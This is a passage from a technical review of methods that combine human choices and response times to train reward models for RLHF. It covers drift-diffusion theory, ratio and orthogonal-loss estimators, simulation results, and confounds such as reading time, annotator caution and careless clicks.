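Response times can still be useful despite these objections, but a developer has to compare times under similar conditions or measure the other causes of variation. Kaufmann and colleagues take the first approach, arguing that the relationship between response speed and preference strength is most reliable within a homogeneous group of comparisons, such as those by one annotator.

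### When people don't know how close the options are

People tend to spend the most time on the closest choices, even though choosing wrongly between two almost equally good snacks makes little difference and a sensible person might just toss a coin. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) explains the extra time by assuming that people don't know in advance how far apart the options are in value, so they have to deliberate to find out that a choice hardly matters.

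In the model, a person choosing between two options starts with a rough expectation of their values, learns from noisy evidence, and incurs a penalty for each moment she continues. If she knew the size of the gap between the values and only had to work out which option was better, a constant evidence threshold would be the best rule for when to decide. When she doesn't know the size, going a while without a clear answer suggests that the gap is small, since a large one would probably have shown up already.

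Suppose she initially expects gaps to be centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2. If the evidence in favor of A reaches 1 after a quarter of a second, her best estimate of the gap is 2, but if it takes two seconds, her best estimate is only 0.44. Further thought is worth less to her in the slower case, because even a mistake would probably make little difference. She should therefore lower her evidence threshold as time passes.

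This account better justifies treating speed as a sign of strength, because in a fast decision the evidence builds up quickly and meets a high threshold. It also predicts that slow choices will be less accurate on average, which fits the reversals that Konovalov and Krajbich observed. But the formulas for choice probability and mean time assume a constant threshold. If annotators lower their thresholds as they deliberate, a developer who uses those formulas could still rank average preferences correctly by speed but would misjudge how much they differ.

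The snack data don't show which version is right. Milosavljevic and colleagues found that letting the thresholds fall over time improved the fit of the simple model when students were in a hurry, but did not significantly improve the fit of a fuller model in which the drift, starting point and non-decision time varied from trial to trial. With only eight students, the experiment had little power to distinguish the two explanations.

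## Learning rewards from choices and response times together

Response times should add the most information where choices are nearly unanimous, so several recent methods train a reward model on both. They all start from one formula, which is exact under the drift-diffusion model. But the formula uses averages, and most preference datasets record only one answer for each pair.

### Dividing the average choice by the average time

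Let Y be +1 if a person chooses A and −1 if she chooses B. Let T be her decision time, which is the response time minus the non-decision time, and set the decision threshold to 1. Under the drift-diffusion model, the average endpoint of the evidence equals r·E[T]. With a threshold of 1, the endpoint of each decision is simply Y, so

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

Suppose someone picks A in 98.2% of repeated judgments, so that the average of Y is 0.964, and takes 0.482 seconds on average. Her utility gap is 0.964/0.482, or 2. If the gap were 3, the average of Y would be 0.995 and the average time 0.332 seconds. Almost all of the increase in the ratio comes from the shorter times. If the threshold is a instead of 1, the ratio equals the utility gap r divided by a.

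The method has to average the choices Y and the response times T separately before dividing. Averaging the ratio Y/T from each answer gives a result that is too large, because a few decisions are very fast and dividing by a tiny time gives a huge number.

| True gap | Average choice divided by average time | Average of the single-answer ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
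| 3 | 3.00 | 3.99 |

The overestimate shrinks from 68% to 33% as the gap grows, so rescaling all the rewards by one factor wouldn't correct it.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) builds a learning method on the same ratio without requiring the drift-diffusion model. The method assumes only that the ratio is finite and that some function in a chosen family matches it for every pair. This makes it more flexible, but the ratio may not equal the utility gap when the drift-diffusion model doesn't hold.

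### Asking the same question many times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio to find a person's favorite option quickly. In a bandit problem, an algorithm learns by repeatedly choosing what to try next. Here it chooses which two options to show, records the person's choice and response time, and must name her favorite within a fixed amount of time. Each option's utility is a weighted sum of its numerical features, so the algorithm only has to learn the weights.

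One of the paper's examples is an online shop that asks customers to buy or skip each product. Most customers skip almost everything, so their choices don't show which products they nearly bought. A slow skip may mean that the customer was close to buying.

The method estimates the weights in two steps:

1. For each question, add up the choices and divide by the total decision time. If a customer answers the same question 20 times in 12 seconds, with 19 skips and one purchase, the choices add up to −18 and the ratio is −1.5.
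2. Use ordinary linear regression to find the feature weights that best predict these ratios, counting each question in proportion to how often the customer answered it.

The algorithm then drops the options with the lowest estimated utilities and spends the next part of its time on the rest, until one is left.

Repeated questions matter in the first step because, with one answer per question, the regression would fit ratios that are too large on average. With ten answers to a question whose true gap is 2, the expected ratio is about 2.09, so most of the bias is gone.

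Li and colleagues also proved how fast the estimates improve as each question gets more answers. With choices alone, a question's contribution to precision is proportional to the variance of the choice, which for a threshold of 1 is 0.42 at a gap of 1 and 0.01 at a gap of 3. With times, their bound uses the mean decision time instead, which is 0.76 and 0.33 at the same gaps. However, the bound uses the shortest mean time in the dataset for every question, so one very easy question weakens the guarantee for all of them. The theory also doesn't show whether times help when preferences are weak.

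They tested this in two kinds of simulation:

- **Artificial preferences.** The researchers generated 100 random problems for each combination of preference strength and threshold, ran each problem 100 times, and allowed 50 questions per run. Using times gave fewer wrong answers about the best option, especially when preferences were strong. When preferences were weak, times added little but did no harm.
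- **Preferences fitted to people.** The researchers took three datasets of human choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant, and ran the algorithm on simulated answers from the fitted models. Using times consistently reduced the error on all three datasets.

The second test uses realistic values for preferences and thresholds, but the simulated people follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the test can't show how well the method works when real people deviate from the model.

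In the simulations, an algorithm that ignores response times did worse on all three datasets when it asked mostly about closely matched options than when it spread its questions more evenly. Standard advice favors close options because those choices are more informative. But the algorithm doesn't know in advance which options are close, and close choices take longer, so it gets fewer answers in the same time.

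### One answer per pair

A developer training a reward model usually can't ask each question ten times, so Sawarni and colleagues replace the averages over repeated answers with predictions from a model trained on many different pairs.

Their starting point is a squared loss. Let $\hat r$ be the reward gap that the model is learning and $\hat t$ an estimate of the mean decision time for the pair. The loss is

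$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat r\,\hat t\,)^2\big].$$

For any pair, this is smallest when $\hat r$ equals the average choice divided by $\hat t$. If $\hat t$ is right, so is $\hat r$, but any error in $\hat t$ causes an error in $\hat r$. Suppose the true gap is 2, so the average choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482 seconds. If the estimated mean time is 20% too low, at 0.386 seconds, the learned gap is 0.964/0.386, or about 2.5. Such errors are likely because mean time is a nonlinear function of the reward gap, even when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

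Sawarni and colleagues correct the problem by adding a term that uses the recorded time T and a rough first estimate of the reward gap, $\tilde r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orthogonal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Y - (T-\hat t\,)\,\tilde r - \hat r\,\hat t\,\big)^2\big].$$

The ratio formula explains why this helps. It implies that the average choice equals the gap times the average time. If people take longer on average than $\hat t$ predicts, the average choice will exceed the gap times $\hat t$, and the new term subtracts an estimate of the excess. With enough data, the remaining error for a pair is

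$$\hat r - r = \frac{(r-\tilde r)\,(\mathbb{E}[T]-\hat t\,)}{\hat t}.$$

The two errors multiply, so if either estimate is exact, the final answer is exact. In the example above, suppose the first estimate of the gap is also 20% too low, at 1.6 instead of 2. The orthogonal loss then gives 2.1, while the naive loss gives 2.5. Statisticians call such a loss Neyman-orthogonal, which means small errors in the preliminary estimates have no first-order effect on the result.

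Training has two stages:

1. Train a preliminary reward model on the choices with the usual log loss, and train a second model to predict decision times.
2. Hold both fixed and train the final reward model with the orthogonal loss.

The developer can use separate halves of the data for the two stages, swap the halves and repeat so that no data is wasted, or use all the data in both stages. Separate data makes the mathematical guarantees stronger because the preliminary models can't have memorized the answers used in the second stage.

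A developer can skip the time model and calculate $\hat t$ from the preliminary reward using the drift-diffusion formula, tanh($\tilde r$)/$\tilde r$. This is convenient but risky for strong preferences, where the preliminary reward model is least reliable. Orthogonality protects against small errors, but the errors in the reward and time estimates multiply, so the final error can still be large when both are large. For example, if the true gap is 2 and the preliminary estimate is 4, the formula gives a mean time of 0.25 seconds and the final estimate is 0.14, which is almost as far off as the preliminary one. If a separate time model underestimated the mean time by 5%, the final estimate would be 1.89.

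### How much precision the times add

The simplest case has one pair, a threshold of 1 and an unknown gap r. In the theorem, this corresponds to a linear reward with a single feature X that always equals 1. Dividing the asymptotic variance by the number of answers gives the variance of the estimate in large samples. For choices alone, the asymptotic variance is cosh²(r), which grows exponentially with r. For the orthogonal loss, it is r/tanh(r), which is close to r once r is above 2.

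| Gap r | Variance, choices only | Variance, with times | Standard error from 1,000 choices | Standard error from 1,000 timed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 2.1 | 0.119 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 101 | 3.0 | 0.318 | 0.055 |

The advantage matches the one in the earlier comparison of timed and untimed choices, which is slight near indifference and reaches a factor of 34 at a gap of 3. The benefit for a real dataset therefore depends on how many of its pairs are nearly unanimous.

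Sawarni and colleagues prove that the advantage extends to rewards with many features. They also give guarantees for more flexible models, including neural networks, as long as rewards are bounded and the preliminary estimates are reasonably good. Their guarantee depends on an average over the pairs in the dataset instead of on the fastest pair, and it doesn't require repeated answers to any pair.

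The two-stage method may be more complicated than it needs to be. Li and colleagues regard maximum likelihood, which picks the reward that makes the observed data most probable, as too slow for this kind of model. Sawarni and colleagues point out that decision time has no simple formula for its probability density. Both objections are reasonable for the full model, but if the threshold is fixed and the decision times are correct, the complicated part of the density doesn't involve r. Maximizing the likelihood then amounts to minimizing

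$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat r^{\,2}\,T - \hat r\,Y.$$

On average, this loss is smallest at E[Y]/E[T], so minimizing it gives the right ratio without a preliminary reward estimate or a model of response times. With a single pair, the variance of the resulting estimate is also r/tanh(r). The gain in precision therefore comes from the response times, and the orthogonal correction mainly repairs a weakness of the naive squared loss. Neither paper compares its method with this simpler loss, which would be a useful baseline.

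A likelihood can also be used in a Bayesian model, which starts with a prior distribution over rewards and updates it after each choice. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) does this for people choosing between options with several criteria. It links the difference in value between two options to the response time through an assumed distribution, such as the Gamma distribution, with longer times for closer values. The prior could also be a Gaussian process, in which similar responses probably have similar rewards. Each timed choice would then shift the estimates for similar responses that nobody has compared, and the model would show how uncertain those estimates are. The accuracy of the estimates still depends on whether the assumed link between value and time is right.

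### Tests of the orthogonal loss

Sawarni and colleagues ran four experiments. In all of them, a computer generated both the choices and the response times from the drift-diffusion model.

- **Linear rewards.** The true reward was a weighted sum of 5 or 10 features. As the researchers increased the size of the weights, the error from choices alone grew rapidly, and the orthogonal loss consistently had the lowest error.
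- **Neural-network rewards.** The true reward came from a random three-layer network. The researchers compared the losses on training sets of different sizes, then tested the learned rewards on 3,000 new pairs.
- **Unknown thresholds.** They trained on 2,000 pairs with true rewards from a random network, and repeated the experiment for eleven thresholds between 0.5 and 2.5. The learner didn't know the threshold, so the researchers used a version of the orthogonal loss that estimates r/a.
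- **Images.** They took pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of about 500,000 examples made by text-to-image models. An existing reward model, PickScore, supplied the true rewards. The orthogonal loss had much lower error than the other losses on this task.

The image experiment uses real prompts and images, which makes the rewards more realistic, but its response times are simulated. The simulated annotators had exactly the noise, threshold and timing that the method assumes. These experiments show that the loss works as the theory predicts, but they don't establish whether human response times contain the signal.

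For the threshold experiment, the table gives the error in the learned rewards and the regret, which is the reward lost by picking whichever option the learned model scores higher.

| Threshold and measure | Choices only | Naive loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, squared error | 13.10 | 10.30 | 9.26 |
| 2.5, squared error | 20.19 | 13.15 | 10.14 |
| 0.5, regret | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
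| 2.5, regret | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

At a threshold of 2.5, the orthogonal loss halved the squared error but reduced regret by only 18%. Its regret was barely lower than the naive loss's, and very slightly higher at two of the eleven thresholds. Response times mostly made the sizes of the learned reward gaps more accurate. Those sizes matter in the final stage of RLHF, but much less for picking the better of two options.

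### Adapting to people outside the training data

A reward model trained on one group of annotators may predict another group's choices poorly. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to avoid retraining the model for each new group. Their transformer uses in-context learning. It takes a few examples of a new person's choices as part of its input and predicts her next choice without any change to its parameters.

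They prove that a simple transformer can't always do this from binary labels. Their model has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine parts of their input. The model averages the person's choices and multiplies that average by a matrix set during training.

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose a person has preference strength θ for longer answers, and the two answers in every pair differ in length by the same amount. If we code choosing the longer answer as +1 and the shorter as −1, her average choice over unlimited examples is tanh(θ/2). To recover θ, the model must multiply this average by θ/tanh(θ/2), which varies from person to person because it depends on θ. If training sets the multiplier to 2.16 for everyone, the model is right for a person with θ = 1. For someone with θ = 4, it predicts that she will choose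 the longer answer 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%. The prediction never goes above 90%, however strong the person's preference is.

The proof by Sun, Xu and Wei doesn't support their conclusion that adapting to unseen people from binary labels is impossible even with expressive transformers and unlimited data. In the same example, a model that could apply the inverse of tanh would recover θ = 4 exactly from an average choice of 0.964. The labels contain the information, but the single linear layer can't decode it. This fits the earlier result that unlimited comparisons with known logistic noise determine the reward.

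Response times make the decoding easier. The ratio of average choice to average time is proportional to the reward gap, so a fixed matrix can recover any new person's preferences. However, the averages again require repeated answers, and the proof assumes that many annotators with identical rewards judge each pair. This is a demanding assumption for a method meant to handle differences between people.

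The researchers tested the idea on new simulated people, whose preferences came from a different distribution than the preferences used in training. They used both the linear-attention model and GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters.

| Model and input | Accuracy, familiar preferences | Accuracy, new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
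| Linear attention, with times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2, with times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Adding response times helped considerably with new preferences but reduced accuracy on familiar ones. Without response times, GPT-2 also did badly on new preferences, though the impossibility proof doesn't cover that model. The cause could be the limited variety of people in its training data rather than missing information in the labels.

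Sun, Xu and Wei also ran a test with human response times recorded in an earlier experiment by Smith and Krajbich, in which 42 people answered between 60 and 200 questions each. Every option was a pair of foods, and the participant would receive one of the two at random. Before choosing, the participants rated each food from −10 to 10, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate the features of each option. They set aside a small group of participants as the new people, trained GPT-2 on the rest, and varied the number of example choices it received.

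| Example choices | New people, choices only | New people, with times | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 63.3% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% | 67.5% | 71.0% |

The 7.4-point accuracy gain for new people with 16 examples is the most direct evidence in this group of papers that recorded human response times can improve a learned preference model. The evidence is still modest, because it comes from a small number of people choosing foods and the features already included each participant's own ratings. The model with response times also trained toward a different target, the ratio of choice to time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the times. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the learned gaps are the right size.

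No one has reported testing any of these methods on people comparing language-model responses. Kaufmann and colleagues had response times for such comparisons and found the signal weak in their dataset, but they used a different method.

### When annotators want different things

Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone shares one reward function, apart from differences that the features capture. If annotators disagree, the ratio averages their individual gaps, weighted by response time. Annotators with strong preferences therefore count for less, because they decide quickly.

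Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A by 0.5 and 25% prefer B by 4. The average preference is 0.63 in favor of B. With a threshold of 1, the choices alone give an estimate of 0.10 in favor of A. Adding response times makes the estimate slightly worse, at 0.13 in favor of A. A developer can use response times to detect that the people who chose B felt strongly, but only by fitting a separate reward for each group or person before averaging. Pooling the data first loses most of that information.

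### When thresholds vary

An unknown threshold matters little if it's the same for everyone, because the developer can absorb the common factor into β. Modest differences in threshold between annotators are also tolerable if each person judges a random mix of pairs. If half the answers come from people with a threshold of 1 and half from people with a threshold of 2, the pooled ratio is always between 60% and 67% of the true gap.

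The serious problem arises when the threshold depends on the question. In the earlier example, the annotator's gap and threshold were both 1 for party invitations and both 2 for medical advice. The ratio of gap to threshold is 1 in both cases, so the method estimates that the preferences are equally strong, although the medical preference is twice as strong. Choices alone overstate the difference. Their log-odds are 2ar, which is 2 for the invitations and 8 for the medical advice, so the medical preference looks four times as strong.

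The threshold multiplies the gap in one estimate and divides it in the other, so it cancels when we multiply the two estimates. Half the log-odds is ar and the ratio is r/a, so their product is r² and its square root is the gap. This gives √(4 × 1), or 2, for the medical advice and √(1 × 1), or 1, for the invitations. Li and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind, from Xiang Chiong and colleagues, and found that it performed less consistently than the simple ratio. But each of their simulated people had a constant threshold, so the test could not show any advantage from handling a varying one. The estimator also needs a choice rate for each pair, and the log-odds are infinite when everyone chooses the same response.

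### When the recorded time is wrong

The formula uses decision time, but a website records total response time, which also includes non-decision time. Li and colleagues found that their method identified the best option about as well when they used total response times instead. This is reassuring for a recommender system, because adding the same delay to every answer usually preserves the order of the options. However, the delay distorts the sizes of the gaps between them. With half a second of non-decision time included, a gap of 1 becomes 0.60 and a gap of 3 becomes 1.20, so the stronger preference looks twice as strong as the weaker one instead of three times.

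The algebra suggests that a small error in the non-decision time has more than the second-order effect on the orthogonal loss that Sawarni and colleagues claim. Orthogonality protects against poor predictions of the recorded times, but not against errors in the records. If every recorded decision time is 0.1 seconds too long, a time model trained on these records will also predict times that are 0.1 seconds too long. The error cancels in the correction term, $T-\hat t$, as the researchers point out, so the correction can't remove it from the other term, $\hat r\,\hat t$. A true gap of 3 comes out as 2.3.

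A few very long times can do even more damage. If an annotator leaves for five minutes before giving one of 100 answers at a gap of 3, the average time rises from 0.33 seconds to 3.3, and the ratio falls from 3 to 0.3. If the preliminary models had learned the right reward and mean time from other data, the orthogonal loss would give about −24, reversing the preference. Capping each time at 5 seconds would bring both estimates back to about 2.6. The formal guarantees for flexible reward models also rely on a cap, but the researchers introduce it for the proof and don't say how to choose one for real annotators.

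The non-decision time also varies between pairs of language-model responses. Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text, but their method treats it as known. Suppose an annotator feels equally strongly about two pairs and deliberates for an average of 10 seconds on each, but the responses in one pair take 10 seconds longer to read. If the developer subtracts the shorter pair's reading time from both, the longer pair will appear to have half the utility gap of the shorter one.

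## What else changes response time

When someone compares two chatbot responses, the recorded response time has four parts:

recorded time = reading + deciding + answering further questions + interruptions

The drift-diffusion formulas describe only the time spent deciding, which may be a few seconds of a response time of several minutes. If a developer infers stronger preferences from faster responses, anything else that changes an annotator's speed also changes how strong her preference appears. Even the time spent deciding depends on more than the utility gap.

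### Reading

At 240 words a minute, an annotator needs 150 seconds to read a pair of responses totaling 600 words, and 15 seconds to read a pair totaling 60. If the annotator has a strong preference in the long pair and decides in 2 seconds, but hesitates for 8 seconds over the short pair, the total response times are 152 and 23 seconds.

| | Long pair, strong preference | Short pair, weak preference |
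|---|---|---|
| Reading | 150 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Deciding | 2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Recorded time | 152 seconds | 23 seconds |

Judging by the recorded times, the preference in the short pair seems much stronger. Subtracting an estimate of the reading time would fix this only if the estimate were very accurate. A 5% error in the estimate for the long pair is 7.5 seconds, more than the difference between the two decision times.

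De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, measured reading during preference annotation. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over it to read, and collected three judgments on each of 1,000 pairs. Annotators who agreed with each other spent 315 milliseconds per word on the responses, while those who disagreed spent 338. We'd expect a difference in this direction if disagreement is a rough sign of weak preferences. For an average pair, the difference is about 6 seconds on top of 86.

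Differences in text length matter far more. The texts, including prompts, had a standard deviation of 225 words, or about 71 seconds of reading at the faster rate. Suppose decision times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds and a correlation of −0.6 with preference strength, and reading time is unrelated to both. Variation in reading time would then hide almost all of the signal, leaving a correlation of only −0.04 between total time and preference strength.

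Reading and deciding also overlap. The basic drift-diffusion model assumes that a person gathers no evidence until the non-decision time ends, but annotators form opinions as they read. De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words toward the ends of responses. They also skipped more of the response they rejected (about 22 words) than of the one they chose (16). The paper suggests that annotators often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. If so, reading time contains some information about preference strength, which would be lost if all of it were subtracted.

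Annotators went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials, most often to the response they eventually chose. This kind of re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. A longer response time could therefore mean either that an annotator was checking a decision she had already made or that she couldn't decide.

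### Complexity

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) notes that economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have often used response time as a proxy for a problem's complexity. On this interpretation, a slow choice between two answers to a tax question means the answers were hard to check, even if the annotator ended up strongly preferring one.

In the drift-diffusion model, we can represent complexity as evidence that builds up more slowly for the same utility gap. If it builds up half as fast, a complex pair with a gap of 2 produces the same choices and decision times as an ordinary pair with a gap of 1. The preference then looks half as strong as it is, and repeating the question doesn't help.

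Looking up information also slows responses. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, discuss whether people are generous by instinct. Even if they are, a generous person may take longer to choose because she has to look up what the other player would receive. Similarly, an annotator who checks a response's sources will seem to have a weaker preference than one who doesn't.

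Complexity can also make preferences look too strong if annotators overlook the difficult part and judge the responses on something easier. For example, an annotator who misses a subtle mistake in a medical answer might quickly choose the better-written response. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people reviewing AI-suggested annotations that contained deliberate errors. Accuracy was only 31% when finding the error required a conceptual understanding of the annotation rules.

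### Speed and caution

Some people are much faster than others. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. If a developer pooled these times and treated faster choices as stronger preferences, the fastest annotator would appear to have strong preferences about almost every pair.

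Some of these differences come from reading speed, and some may come from caution. Consider two annotators with different decision thresholds:

- The cautious annotator has a threshold of 2 and a utility gap of 1. She takes 1.93 seconds to decide on average and chooses the better response 98% of the time.
- The hasty annotator has a threshold of 1 and no preference. He takes 1.00 seconds on average and is equally likely to choose either response.

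Ranking these judgments by speed would usually place a random choice above a preference that the cautious annotator would almost always repeat. Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) record people's confidence as well as their response times, which avoids equating speed with certainty. Their classification has separate categories for people who choose quickly but remain unsure and people who choose slowly but end up confident.

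Caution also varies from one decision to the next. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann cite an experiment by Wilcox in which people took longer to choose between lotteries when the task was complex and the financial incentives were higher. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* proposes a model in which people first roughly judge how difficult a choice is, then weigh the effort of thinking further against the confidence they would gain. So even if an annotator's response times are compared only with her own, extra care over medical advice can make a strong preference look weak.

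### Changes during a session

Annotators may become less careful as a session goes on. In Bhui's *Falling Behind*, participants judged the direction of moving dots, and some received an indication of how long the block of trials would take. After that time had passed, these participants spent less time gathering evidence, even though this reduced their rewards. Annotators who expect to finish by a certain time might do the same.

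Suppose an annotator's threshold falls from 1 to 0.8 during a session, while her utility gap on each pair stays at 1. Her mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.53 seconds. A developer who assumes the threshold is still 1 would infer from the shorter time that the gap had grown to about 1.8, even though she now chooses the better response only 83% of the time, down from 88%.

Annotators can also respond faster with practice, as they learn where the buttons are and what the instructions mean, which makes their later preferences look stronger. Fatigue can have the opposite effect if it slows their reading. Randomizing the order of the pairs, as de Langis and colleagues did, prevents these changes from consistently affecting one kind of pair more than another, but doesn't remove them.

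### Careless clicks and interruptions

Careless clicks are particularly harmful because they combine an unreliable label with a very short time. With a threshold of 1, the best-fitting gap is 1 divided by the decision time, so a random click after a tenth of a second looks like a gap of 10.

Even a few such clicks can make up a large share of the preferences that appear strongest. De Langis and colleagues excluded 1.9% of trials because participants had read less than 10% of the words, though some of these may have been accidents. At that rate, 1,000 judgments would include 19 by people who had barely looked at the text. If all 19 were among the fastest 50, they would make up 38% of that group.

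Speed alone is a poor way to identify careless annotators. In *Bias in the Loop*, the correlation between time and accuracy was below 0.04, and the average time was 55 seconds for both correct and incorrect annotations. Slower participants were more accurate only in statistical models that also included factors such as age, attitudes toward AI and the experimental condition.

The story study, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, kept an unusually fast annotator, noting that this person was a professional reader. To further support that choice, it reports that removing the annotator changed overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. But that check wouldn't necessarily catch random clicking. If six annotators favored one model 60% of the time and a seventh clicked at random, the overall rate would be 58.6%, so removing the seventh would change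 it by only 1.4 points.

Interruptions lengthen the recorded response time and make preferences look weaker. An interruption such as a phone call probably has nothing to do with the pair being compared, so it mostly adds noise. However, annotators are more likely to be interrupted during long pairs because these take longer to read.

### Further questions on the same clock

Many annotation interfaces ask for more than a choice. In MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, the recorded time also includes the time annotators spent judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating how strong their preference was, and giving reasons for their choice. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these extra questions may be why response time was a poor guide to preference strength in that dataset.

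*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) gives an idea of how much time such questions add. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds in a longer procedure where they also marked specific passages. The extra 36 seconds add only 9% to the total but could easily exceed the time spent on the choice itself.

Extra questions can reverse the relationship between speed and preference strength. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages in each response, so the additional time comes to roughly 4 seconds per passage. An annotator who strongly dislikes a response might mark five more passages than usual, which would add about 19 seconds and make her strong preference look weak.

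### Timing the choice separately

An interface could start the clock when the annotator says she has finished reading and stop it when she chooses, before any further questions. The recorded time would exclude most of the reading and all of the other questions, but caution or carelessness would still affect it.

It also assumes that people decide after they finish reading. An annotator who made up her mind halfway through the second response would just click the button, whether her preference was strong or weak. Technical delays also matter more when times are this short. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann list differences in software, hardware and network delays as sources of measurement error.

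Developers could instead record how annotators move through the text, as de Langis and colleagues did. This can help distinguish annotators who check one response a final time from those who switch repeatedly between the two. However, the method requires annotators to read blurred text with a mouse, which is less natural and, according to some pilot participants, slower.

### Adjusting for length and annotator

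Comparing response times only within each annotator's own judgments removes constant differences in speed between annotators, but it also hides real differences in how much they care. An annotator with strong preferences about every pair and one with only weak preferences will both still have a fastest and a slowest judgment.

These adjustments made little difference in MultiPref, where the signal is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among annotators as a stand-in for preference strength. Across the whole dataset, its correlation with response time was −0.05, meaning that faster answers went with more agreement. Within the typical annotator's judgments, the correlation was −0.08. Also restricting the comparison to texts of similar length brought it back to −0.05.

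Adjusting for length removed part of the signal because annotators agreed slightly less on longer texts (a correlation of −0.07) and took longer to judge them (a correlation of 0.47). The standard partial correlation formula gives −0.05 between time and agreement from these figures with length held constant, which matches the result.

Even if length had been unrelated to agreement, adjusting for it wouldn't have helped much. Length and response time have a correlation of 0.47, so length explains about 22% of the variation in response time. Removing that variation would strengthen a correlation of −0.08 only to about −0.09. Finer length groups also leave fewer judgments to compare within each group. When Kaufmann and colleagues divided each annotator's judgments into 32 length groups, 42% of all comparisons were alone in their group.

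### Trimming and attention checks

Developers often discard extreme times. The study of marked passages, for example, excluded times more than 1.5 interquartile ranges from the median (the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the data). If the median were 400 seconds and the interquartile range 200, this rule would keep everything up to 700 seconds. A 400-second comparison interrupted by a four-minute phone call would be recorded as 640 seconds and kept.

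Trimming slow responses can also remove real evidence of weak preferences. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, a cutoff at 2 seconds removes 11% of an indifferent person's decisions, but only 0.3% of decisions with a preference gap of 2. The mean time falls from 1.00 to 0.78 seconds for the indifferent person and stays at about 0.48 seconds for the gap of 2, so the two preferences look more alike.

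The cutoff for excluding outlying response times can change the conclusion. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann describe a dispute over whether people cooperate more when they decide quickly. Rand and colleagues found that they do, but Tinghög and colleagues argued that there was no clear relationship once they included some of the outlying times. A developer should therefore check whether the results hold under several cutoffs.

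Attention checks target careless answers more directly. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the responses, which annotators are most likely to skip. These questions can identify people who haven't read the text, but they can't distinguish a slow, careful annotator from one with a weak preference. Annotators who expect the questions will probably also read more slowly and skip less.

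Another option is to remove annotators who answer inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that this reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The size of that effect doesn't show that the remaining judgments are more accurate. Some annotators are inconsistent because they are careless, but others have weak preferences, and removing people with weak preferences can make preferences look more decisive than they are.

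### Why adjusting for difficulty can erase the signal

Much of what makes a choice slow can be the small utility gap that a developer wants to measure, so comparing response times only among equally difficult pairs can remove differences in that gap. In *The allocation of time in decision-making*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2009) asked people to make 27 choices between payments at different times. A model in which people spend less time when the options differ more in value explained 54% of the variation in average decision time.

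Suppose annotators rate the difficulty of each comparison, and the developer compares times only among pairs with the same rating. If a high rating mostly means that the two responses seemed about equally good, all the pairs in that group will have small gaps in perceived quality, and the remaining differences in time will come mainly from noise and other confounds. Grouping pairs by how often annotators disagreed would cause the same problem.

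A better approach is to measure a problem's complexity separately from how close the person is to indifference. Moffatt (2005), in *Stochastic Choice and the Allocation of Cognitive Effort*, estimated people's risk aversion from their choices between risky options, then calculated how close each person was to indifference on each problem. His model of decision time included this closeness along with the problem's complexity, the financial incentives and the person's experience with the task. With the other factors controlled for, people still spent significantly more time on problems where they were close to indifference.

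For chatbot responses, a developer could measure complexity by counting the factual claims an annotator would need to check. This count doesn't depend on how anyone judged the pair, but it could still be related to preference strength, as length was in MultiPref. Closeness is harder to measure. Moffatt could estimate it from each person's other choices because a single risk-aversion parameter described much of what mattered in the task. Preferences between chatbot responses depend on many more qualities, so the same approach would need far more choices from each annotator.

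## What agreement among annotators measures

Response time is hard to interpret because reading, caution and interruptions all affect it. A developer can instead show the same pair of responses to several people and count how many choose each one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the counts convert directly into a utility gap. But the developer has to pay for each extra judgment, and the conversion works only if the annotators want the same things.

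### When a vote share measures strength

Asking 100 people once each gives the same estimate of the utility gap between responses A and B as asking one person 100 times, if everyone has the same gap and people err independently. Each vote then has the same probability of going to A, so the log-odds of the votes estimate the gap.

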